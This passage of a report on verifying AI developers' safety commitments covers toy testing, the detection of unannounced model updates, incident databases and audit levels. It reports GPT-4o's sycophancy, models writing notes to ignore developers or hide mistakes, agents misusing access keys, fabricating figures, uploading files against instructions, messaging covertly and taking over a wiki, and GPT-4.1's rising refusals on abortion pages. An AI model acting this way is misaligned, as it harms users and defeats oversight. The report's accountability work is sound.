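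4. Hold enough long conversations. PIRG advises parents to test a toy for at least an hour because 15 minutes is too short. If a toy fails in one hour-long conversation out of five, the formula for discovery sampling gives a minimum of 14 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

5. Repeat the test after every known update and at regular intervals. FoloToy changed Kumma's safeguards through its cloud system, so a bear that is already in a child's bedroom can get better or worse. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warned that a bear bought in November may change by February.

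6. Send the same evidence to the developer and the customer on the same day. Then record when each one replies, when the developer restricts access, when the customer changes the product, and when the product first passes a retest.

A failure rate would also make products easier to compare. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a test of three AI toys by an American group that reviews media for families, found that 27 percent of the outputs were not appropriate for children. The group's definition of "appropriate" may be broader than a developer's rule, so a checker should score each reply against the rule's wording.

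Testers who also use the API, for example to see how the model behaves without the customer's instructions, may breach OpenAI's terms, which prohibit "unsolicited safety testing". It is unclear whether that covers someone who only buys an AI teddy bear and talks to it. The rule is awkward for OpenAI because the company learned about one such bear, Kumma, from people who had tested it without being asked.

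The timing of the notice can also help show whether visibility matters. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG's report came out, so nobody can tell whether it was responding to the evidence or to the publicity. PIRG had earlier asked OpenAI about toys in general, and OpenAI may not have seen Kumma's replies before the report. A checker could send the evidence privately and wait a week before publishing. If developers usually act within that week, publicity is not the main reason they enforce their rules, but it probably is if they usually act the day after the story appears. When a toy could hurt a child, the checker may decide that even a week is too long to wait.

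## Detecting model updates that were not announced

A system card describes the version of a model that the developer tested. If the developer later retrains the model without changing its name, users may get a version that the card doesn't cover. The new version may be safer, or it may lack a safeguard that the card reports.

Small updates also get less testing than flagship models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes safety checks on every model the company considers deploying. But OpenAI tests only "potentially frontier models" for severe risks such as hacking, and describes its tests in a system card only for "big new launches". For most updates, outsiders have no system card to read and may not know that anything changed.

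### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, the company wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. Instead the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

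OpenAI's second account, from 2 May, explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

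In OpenAI's checks, the update generally scored well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

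The company could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous model version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI listed the update in its release notes for 25 April, which mentioned memory and problem-solving in science and mathematics. The company later admitted that the notes had too little information and that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effects to be subtle. Zhu might have counted the update as partly announced if it had been a change to a safety framework.

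OpenAI then promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT proactively, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of each incremental update it announced. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or sycophancy, even if the other results looked good. Near the end of the same post, OpenAI makes a weaker promise to "try to communicate" subtle changes that matter to users. The promise to announce updates is about ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover updates that reach only the API.

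### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

The company's release notes are the main evidence:

| Change | Date of the notice | Known limitations listed? |
|---|---|---|
| New version of o4-mini, about the start of June 2025 | 6 June, when OpenAI withdrew it | No |
| Upgrade to the voice mode | 7 June 2025 | Yes |
| GPT-5 Instant's replies to people in distress | 3 October 2025 | No |
| Shorter thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 10 January 2026 | 4 February 2026 | No |
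| Four changes to the tone or style of Instant models | 22 January, 10 February, 16 March and 28 May 2026 | No |

OpenAI has announced some very small updates. The March 2026 update reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". Sam Altman described the February update as "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026).

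The o4-mini update is the clearest apparent lapse. OpenAI made the update about a month after the promise and mentioned it in the notes only after its monitoring had found a problem. People could use o4-mini in ChatGPT at the time, though OpenAI didn't specify in the notice where the faulty version ran. OpenAI probably didn't keep its promise in this case, unless it announced the update somewhere else.

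The January change to thinking time is harder to classify. OpenAI deliberately shortened thinking time for two settings and accidentally shortened it for a third, Extended. It could have announced the deliberate changes 25 days earlier, but could not have announced the accidental one until it discovered it. OpenAI might reply that thinking time is a setting, not a model update, much as Google treated Deep Think as a setting of its flagship.

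A similar dispute arose in September 2025, when ChatGPT began passing some messages to a model the user had not chosen. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quoted a user who complained of "silent overrides". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had started testing a safety system for sensitive and emotional topics. The Decoder pointed out that the company had described such switching earlier that month, but for moments of "acute distress". The models had not changed, so the promise arguably didn't apply, but users were still getting replies from a model they hadn't picked.

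OpenAI's record of disclosing known limitations is weaker. In its notice for the voice upgrade, OpenAI warned of lower audio quality and stray sounds resembling advertisements. Its notices for the five later updates to Instant models list no limitations. OpenAI may not have known of any, but that would be surprising for five updates in a row.

All of this depends on what OpenAI chose to disclose. To find an update that a developer never mentions, outsiders have to test the model repeatedly.

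### Log-probability tracking

A language model writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every token it could use. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Retraining usually alters most of a model's weights, so these numbers shift even if the reply stays the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used this to watch for changes:

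1. Every hour, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens (between 5 and 20, depending on the provider).
2. Average each token's log probability over 24 hourly requests, and do the same for the 24 before them.
3. Find the size of the difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences. The result is S.
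4. Raise an alarm if S is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

The averages are needed because identical requests return slightly different numbers, depending on which processor handles them and which other requests it handles at the same time. An S of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

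In laboratory tests, the researchers could detect a single extra step of training on one conversation. Hourly checks with their method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a method that repeats 100 algebra questions.

The researchers then followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, served by hosting companies such as Fireworks and Nebius. Of the other three, one was at xAI and two were on Microsoft's Azure. Most of the changes are therefore evidence about hosting companies, not about the developers who made the safety commitments.

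None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered an alarm. The researchers watched them for a combined 6.9 years, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ 6.9, or about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The result is still consistent with a large change to each endpoint every two or three years, and smaller changes could be more frequent because the alarm threshold was high.

The method works only where the API returns log probabilities, as 23 percent of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded did. A provider could also recognise the "x" requests and send them to an old copy of the model, though doing so would look much worse than an unannounced update if anyone found out.

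### Border-input tracking

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely tokens are almost equally probable.

The checker sets the temperature to zero so the model always picks the most likely token. Most prompts then get the same first word every time, but when two tokens are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences decide between them and the answer varies. The checker finds these prompts by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping any that get more than one answer. A slight change to the model often breaks the tie, and the prompt then gets the same answer every time.

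The researchers chose up to five of these prompts for each of 53 endpoints and sent each prompt 50 times to record the usual mix of answers. They then sent each prompt three times a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if a new mix of answers lasted at least four days, which happened at eight endpoints.

The changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of the eight. On 29 January the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many parameters. The endpoints in this study were mostly cheap, averaging $0.38 per million input tokens, so the results provide little evidence about expensive flagship models.

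### False alarms under hourly checks

A checker who tests a model every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 438 of those tests would raise a false alarm even if the model never changed.

Suppose an endpoint answers a certain prompt "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. In each check, the checker sends the prompt n times and raises an alarm if only one of the two answers appears. If the model hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is

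2 × (1/2)ⁿ

| Requests per check | Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 2,190 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 17 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 0.017, or one in 60 years |

If an update breaks the tie so that the model always answers "Yes", every later check will raise an alarm. The checker could therefore send only 10 requests per check and act only after two alarms in a row. Two false alarms in a row would occur about once in 30 years.

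These figures assume an exact tie and independent replies. If the model answers "Yes" 90 percent of the time, there is a 12 percent chance that 20 requests in a row will all get "Yes", and hourly checks will raise more than 1,000 false alarms a year, so the checker needs a large first sample to measure the split. Waiting several days before counting a change, as the researchers did, also helps avoid false alarms, because a busy server can disturb the mix of answers for a few hours.

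### AI Watchman and changes in refusals

Both of these methods can show that a model has changed but not how its behaviour differs. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals instead. About every two weeks, it asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and counts how often they refuse. The pages are encyclopedic in tone, so a refusal is more likely to be caused by the topic than by the wording.

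Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. The following week, GPT-5 refused two pages about abortion that it had previously repeated, which raised its refusal rate in that category from 0 to 20 percent. The researchers found no announcement of a change in OpenAI's policy on abortion.

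Each topic has at most ten pages, and AI Watchman requests each page only once per round, so some of these jumps could be due to chance. The researchers therefore sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model explicitly refused "Abortion", which it had only recently begun to refuse, 88 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control. But it also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds.

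The repeats show how GPT-4.1 behaved after the jump, but there was no equally large set from before it. There is still some evidence of a real change. GPT-4.1 repeated the "Abortion" page in two earlier rounds, which would happen only about 1 percent of the time if its chance of refusing had always been 88 percent.

Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking covered GPT-4.1 that August and raised no alarm on any OpenAI endpoint. Both results can be right, since a small adjustment could change refusals on a few sensitive pages without changing the response to the prompt "x" enough to cross the very high alarm threshold. The rise in refusals on Israel may also have been partly chance, as Dai and colleagues do not report checking it with repeats. About 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, which also makes them harder to interpret as a safety policy.

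### A reversal within two months

The endpoint gpt-5-chat-latest showed the largest change in behaviour in these studies. Kirgis and colleagues based their study on Spiral-Bench, a test of delusional conversations, and compared their API results from early October 2025 with its creator's results from mid-August. Both sets of tests used the same 14 opening messages, and GPT-5 graded both. In August the endpoint's score for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, was roughly ten times its score for protective behaviour, such as referring the user to help. By October the protective score was about ten times the harmful one.

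GPT-4o's API results were roughly the same on both dates, so a difference in method between the two teams probably doesn't explain the reversal.

OpenAI may well have announced the update responsible. On 3 October, at about the time of the tests, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5 Instant to help people in distress. Its documentation says gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. But the announcement mentioned only ChatGPT users, so API customers would have had to know that the endpoint followed ChatGPT to realise that their own products might change too.

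Although this change was an improvement, it made the August results out of date. Someone who relied on them in October would have judged the model far too harshly. If the update had instead made the model dangerous, the same person would have trusted it.

### What a detected change can mean

An alarm doesn't show what caused it. The provider may have retrained the model, compressed it to save money, edited its system prompt, or only moved it to different hardware. Retraining might call for a new safety test, but a hardware change normally wouldn't.

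Some changes also surprise the developer. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's replies worse and went unidentified for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Grok also ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times that year. Two of these incidents were blamed on employees and one on a faulty update. A developer can't announce such changes in advance, but it can disclose them afterwards.

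If the endpoint belongs to a reseller, the checker should also confirm that it serves the right model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour, because different models favour different answers. The test sends five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored set from a trusted endpoint. For the four models in the study's cost analysis, it was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost less than five cents per test. An endpoint that serves the right model can still fail if its settings have been changed without disclosure.

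### Do dated version names help?

A customer who wants a stable model can use an endpoint with a date in its name, if the developer offers one. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, which is good evidence that OpenAI kept this version stable.

A fixed model name is useful only if the provider keeps serving the same model under it. Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model that had a version number in its name, and customers who missed the changelog entry would have received a different model without changing anything. Filters that run outside the model may also change while a dated name stays the same. Dated names don't help people who use the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI decides when to replace a version.

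Staying on an old version can also mean missing improvements. A customer who had fixed the GPT-5 version in August 2025 to avoid surprises would have missed the October improvement for people in distress. For a product used by vulnerable people, it may be better to accept updates and test each one.

### Following an alarm with a safety retest

A checker who detects a change needs a short test to find out whether it affected safety. The checker has to prepare for this test in advance, because the old version may no longer be available once the change is detected.

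When tracking begins, the checker could write 60 requests based on the promises, send each one five times and save the replies. Some requests should be borderline, since a model's answers to those are likely to change first. The checker also needs a few harmless requests as controls, like the "Skilled worker" page. If the promise concerns people in distress, some tests should be long conversations, and the 14 openings used by Kirgis and colleagues are a good start for these.

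After an alarm, the checker repeats the detection test from a second account and looks for a notice from the developer. If the change persists, the checker resends the 60 requests with the same settings. The graders then judge the old and new replies without knowing which are which.

Suppose the usual verdict changes for nine of the 60 requests, with eight replies becoming less safe and one safer. If the update had no overall effect on safety, a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of 20/512, or about 4 percent. That justifies a larger test, with perhaps 100 repeats of each affected request, before the checker reports that the model has become less safe.

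The checker's conclusion depends on what the developer promised. If the larger test finds clearly more harmful answers than the developer promised to allow, the checker concludes "not met", whatever caused the change. If the developer promised to announce every model update, the checker concludes "cannot tell" until someone establishes that the model itself changed. A promise to test each new version also gets "cannot tell", because the developer may have run the tests without publishing them.

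The checker can send the developer the date of the change and both sets of replies, and ask what happened, but it may not get an answer. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes in the summer of 2025, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

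## Reading incident databases

If a developer won't explain a change in its model, a checker can still search several public databases for reports that the model has harmed someone. These databases are good for finding cases, but they contain far more reports about famous products than obscure ones, so a checker can't tell which products are safer by counting entries.

### The main databases

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which to include. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. A danger that has not yet led to such an event is an "issue". Several articles about one event count as one incident. Editors record the alleged developer, the organisation or person using the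 system, the people harmed and the product. The standard form has no separate field for the country or the model version.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, takes its cases from the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AI models sort clusters of articles into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. A model then writes the summary and fills in details such as the type of harm and the country. The OECD is still developing a way for outsiders to submit cases.

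MIT's *How is AI harming us?* presents the third database, a tracker that uses AI to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. The tracker is not an independent source, so a checker who finds an event in both databases should count it once. The classifications also need checking, since the pilot study in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight AI models with two experts on only ten incidents.

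| Database | Who supplies cases | Developer and product | Country | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with review by editors | Separate fields | No separate field | At least 1,600 incidents |
| OECD monitor | News outlets, sorted by AI | In the title or summary, if known | Recorded | About 18,000 incidents and hazards |
| MIT tracker | AI Incident Database | As in the source | As in the source | 1,600 incidents |

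The OECD's total is larger partly because it includes hazards and duplicates. Its software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

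### Which harms get into the databases

According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The study linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. That may reflect OpenAI's fame and number of users more than its safety.

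The size of the language bias is hard to measure. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third collection. All three rely mainly on English-language sources. The researchers didn't record the country of each incident, so they could not report how the cases were distributed across countries. They also expect slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, to be undercounted because they seldom produce an event that a journalist can report.

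Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that growing interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says under-reporting is probably the much stronger effect.

When an API customer's product, such as a toy or a bank's chatbot, fails, a journalist may name the company that sells it without knowing whose model it uses. Atherton and McGregor sensibly tell editors not to guess the developer, but this means some failures of a developer's model will never appear under the developer's name.

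### Why raw counts mislead

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines how much people use a system, how often it causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report that harm. In symbols that a checker can put numbers to:

expected reports = uses × harms per use × chance that a harm is noticed and reported

Here is an invented example:

| | Flagship | Minor product |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 2 million |
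| Harms per million conversations | 1 | 5 |
| Total harms | 100 | 10 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 2% |
| Expected reports | 10 | 0.2 |

If reports arrive independently, the chance of finding none for the minor product is e^(−0.2), or 82 percent. A checker would probably see about ten reports for the flagship and none for the minor product, even though the minor product causes harm five times as often.

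Dividing reports by the number of conversations doesn't solve the problem. Both products have 0.1 expected reports per million conversations, because the minor product's higher harm rate and lower reporting rate cancel out. The checker would also need to know what share of each product's harms gets reported, which is rarely available.

An empty record for the minor product is weak evidence that it is safe. By the rule of three, a count of zero is consistent with up to about three expected reports. With 2 million conversations and a 2 percent chance that any given harm is reported, that allows up to about 3 ÷ (2,000,000 × 0.02), or 75 harms per million conversations. The product could therefore be 75 times as dangerous as the flagship and still have no entries in the database.

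Combining minor products helps only to a limited extent. Fifty products like this one would together have 100 million conversations and cause 500 harms, but the expected number of reports would be ten, the same as for a flagship that caused 100 harms. About 41 of the fifty would have no reports.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a real case in which the incident count rose while the estimated harm rate fell. The AI Incident Database had two entries matching their question about chatbots and self-harm for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and that about 2.4 million of these received a harmful or inadequate response. For 2025, they estimated 12 million such conversations, 4 million of which received a harmful or inadequate response. The estimated share therefore fell from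 60 to 33 percent.

These estimates are rough. The researchers applied figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, including its own ratings of its models' replies, to every major chatbot. Their model gave a weight of only 59 percent to the conclusion that use had grown while the harm rate fell. But even if the true harm rate stayed the same, the sixfold rise in entries would give the false impression that each conversation had become riskier.

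### What a checker can learn from individual entries

A single well-documented entry can establish a breach, even if the database is missing many other cases. Entries are therefore a good source of leads for targeted checks.

The AI Incident Database also helps show when a developer responded to an incident. Its editors can record actions such as suspending a system, updating a model or compensating a victim. Suppose a chatbot harms someone on 3 March, a newspaper reports it on 10 March, and the developer switches off the feature on 12 March. If the developer had received a complaint on 4 March, the delay would suggest that it was reacting to the newspaper report rather than the complaint.

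The checker should confirm the first date against the original reports. If editors can't establish when the harm happened, they may use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, the date of an article. A developer that took six months to act could then appear to have acted within a week.

The databases can also show that a promised fix did not work. The AI Incident Database uses the term "variant" for a separate incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If a developer announces a fix in May and a variant occurs in August, the checker has a reason to retest the product. In the OECD monitor, an apparent repeat may only be a late article about the original event. The checker also needs the developer's changelog to see which version was running during each incident.

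Some useful evidence may not qualify as an incident. The guide normally excludes errors that occur only in testing and harm nobody, so it would seem to exclude a consumer group's tests of a toy such as Kumma. Practice is less strict, since three of the twelve entries that Mengesha and colleagues matched for 2025 were reports of safety tests. A test may be the only evidence available for a minor product, so a checker should also search the "issues".

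### Coding entries by visibility and promise

To use a set of entries as evidence about promises, a checker can follow these steps:

1. Save a dated copy of the database, then take every entry from a chosen period or a random sample of them. Later edits can change the counts.
2. Merge duplicates. Set aside hazards, general articles and anything that doesn't involve a deployed product.
3. Read the original reports to identify the developer, product, access route, country and version. Write "unknown" if they don't establish one of these.
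4. Rate the product's visibility, ignoring coverage of the incident itself.
5. Find the promises in force on the date of the incident, and give each indicator one of the usual four answers.
6. Record when the developer responded and whether the failure happened again.

Six entries in the OECD monitor show how much this sorting can remove. They are illustrations chosen by hand, so they can't show how common each problem is. Three are about OpenAI:

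- *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026)
- *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (OECD, 2026)
- *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (OECD, 2025)

The others are three cases from the OECD's list. The first, which the OECD dates to May 2026, involved fake sensitive images of students in Đồng Nai, Vietnam. The second was an attempt to defraud an elderly man with an AI-generated image, and the third was a copyright dispute in the Vietnamese fashion industry.

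| Entry | Visibility | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 deletes files | Flagship | Cannot tell yet whether OpenAI met its promise to publish limitations |
| OpenAI disbands a safety team | No deployment | Set aside |
| OpenAI warns about future models | No deployment | Set aside |
| Fake images of students | Unknown until someone identifies the tool | Cannot tell |
| Attempted fraud | Unknown until someone identifies the tool | Cannot tell |
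| Fashion copyright dispute | Unknown until someone identifies the tool | Cannot tell |

OpenAI had warned about potential risks before GPT-5.6 deleted users' files, according to the OECD's summary. To decide whether the indicator is met, a checker would have to find that warning and see whether it covered deleting files without permission. Even if it did, the warning would not show that OpenAI had kept its other promises, such as its promise to have adequate safeguards.

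The titles of the two Vietnamese entries name no developer, and the OECD's explanation of the fraud case refers only to "the AI system". The tools may have been minor products, well-known ones, or models from developers that never made a safety commitment. If the checker dropped the unknown cases, the only deployment left would be a flagship, so the checker should report the number of unknown cases next to the results.

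### What developers disclose themselves

A developer can see failures that journalists never hear about. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six cases. Outside researchers had already found roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a long-dormant German wiki, as SiliconANGLE described in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident. According to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, the incident dated from May and OpenAI had known about it.

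Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, and Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, described the cases:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote notes telling itself to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 of them.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote notes telling itself to conceal mistakes.
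- A model searched for other people's exposed access keys, then invented earnings figures that it couldn't find.
- Models uploaded files to public websites to obtain a citation or search for an image, without asking the user.
- Models in separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal software store.
- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

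Under the new process, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company has wrongly withheld a case can appeal to senior leaders.

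To check whether OpenAI met these targets, an outsider needs to know when staff flagged the case and which track they chose for it. The targets also don't cover the time OpenAI takes to notice a problem. OpenAI described the six reports as covering behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, yet the earliest example dated from October 2025. If both are right, more than four months passed before OpenAI noticed that behaviour.

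The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI can decide not to publish a case. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws didn't cover events like those on the wiki and that expanding them would be a more durable solution. Some laws require developers to report serious incidents to governments, but Mengesha and colleagues note that those reports don't have to be made public.

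Minor products may be eligible for OpenAI's reports, since an OpenAI researcher said the company wanted to be more open about misalignment in training, evaluations and deployment. But the first six reports offer little evidence that OpenAI will include such products. At least three of the cases occurred in training, and the press accounts name only two models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework also covers misalignment, not every kind of harm. If a customer's toy gives a child dangerous advice because its maker wrote a poor system prompt, OpenAI might reasonably classify that as a failure of the product's safeguards rather than misalignment.

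Counting these disclosures would also penalise the developers that look hardest for problems, since a developer that published nothing would add nothing to the count. A similar problem has already affected the AI Incident Database, where the estimated number of harms in entries matching Mengesha and colleagues' search rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two general entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, and one was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

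OpenAI could make its reports more useful for this comparison by publishing the number of flagged cases for each model, including zeros, and how much of each model's traffic it monitors. Readers could then tell whether OpenAI reported zero cases for a small model after examining a million conversations or after examining none.

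## Getting the developer's records and deciding whether a promise was broken

OpenAI decides which cases go into its misalignment reports, and most other evidence about minor releases is incomplete in a similar way. Outsiders can read a system card and test a product, but they usually can't find out whether the developer tested the release privately, who approved it or which safeguards were on. Many "cannot tell" answers won't change until someone outside the company sees its records.

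### Which records to ask for

Five kinds of record would settle most of these questions:

| Record | What it should contain | A question it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Full deployment register | Every model, version, product and country, with start and end dates | How many times did OpenAI update ChatGPT's models without a notice? |
| Launch approvals | Who approved the release, when, and what they had read | Did anyone review GPT-4 before Microsoft tested it in India? |
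| Test results tied to version numbers | The exact version, the settings and the date of each test | Did Google test the upgraded Deep Think before launch? |
| Exemptions granted | The reason, the person who agreed to it and the date | Did anyone at xAI formally excuse Grok Code Fast 1 from the honesty limit? |
| Safeguard settings for each product and country | Which filters and age checks were on, with a history of changes | Does a filter in the app also run in the API? |

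The register should include withdrawn releases and models that only the company's staff use. A checker also needs a way to test whether the register is complete, such as comparing it with customers' bills or records of the company's computer use. The company should explain any deployment that earned money or used a lot of computing power but is missing from the register.

The date of a record matters as much as its content. An approval from the day before a launch is much better evidence that someone reviewed the release than a memo written the week after a journalist asked about it, even if the memo is accurate. The checker should therefore ask for the original files with their edit histories, not a summary the company prepared for the review.

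Developers have good reasons to keep some of their records private. For example, a list of the requests that a biology filter blocks would help someone trying to get around it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could read such material on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and that the public could get a redacted report. Companies already share confidential files in a similar way during mergers, when a separate "clean team" reads a rival's files but takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest.

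### Four levels of assurance

An outside researcher can only ask for these records. An auditor can get them through a contract, but how much an audit proves depends on what the contract allows. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear to readers of an audit report:

| Level | Usual length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
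|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, and some internal documents | Gaps between the documents and real practice, undisclosed systems, any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of test logs, approval records, past incidents, staff interviews, and systems with their safeguards removed | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
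| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 would be very difficult at best and AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

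At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers get. Comparing the models is especially useful for endpoints, because it could reveal an unannounced update.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to assess the whole company, to avoid abstraction errors such as judging every product by one model. They call one of these errors "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines only the developer's best-known system and could miss a riskier one, such as a smaller and cheaper model, a preview for business partners or a special version for a particular customer. Another is "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but someone relaxes a filter or connects a new tool after the audit.

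An AAL-1 audit of a flagship therefore provides almost no evidence about a developer's minor products. It could even mislead customers if they take it as a verdict on the whole company. AAL-2 is the lowest level that could help show whether developers keep their promises equally well for flagship and minor products, and only if the sample includes enough minor releases.

The proposal also leaves out some low-visibility deployments, because it covers companies that develop frontier AI but not those that only build products on someone else's model. An auditor could ask OpenAI how it monitors toy makers, but would not audit a toy maker such as FoloToy.

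### Why the auditor should draw the sample

An AAL-2 auditor has to assume that the sampled items are representative of the rest. That assumption fails if the developer chooses them. For the developer with 120 low-visibility deployments and breaches in six, a random sample of 47 would include at least one breach about 95 percent of the time. But if the developer knew which six had breaches, it could hand over 47 files without breaches and pass.

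Even an honest developer can give an auditor an unrepresentative sample. If an auditor asks for "a few typical launches", a helpful employee will probably send the ones with complete paperwork, and those are the launches where someone was paying attention to the rules.

A fair procedure might start with the developer delivering the full register. The auditor saves a copy and checks it for missing entries. Only after this check, the auditor draws a random sample and tells the developer which files to hand over, with a deadline of a few days so that nobody has time to create them. The developer can explain why a file is missing, but can't offer a different launch instead.

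If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it (an "adverse inference"). They also want the audit report to list what the auditor could not examine and explain why. A missing test result that an outsider would mark "cannot tell" can count against the company in an audit.

The auditor also needs freedom to choose its methods. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can currently influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. For example, a company could invite an auditor in for the three weeks after a flagship launch, when its files are in their best order.

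### The auditors due by 31 December

The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The published deadlines don't specify how much access the auditors will get, which products they will examine or who will see their findings.

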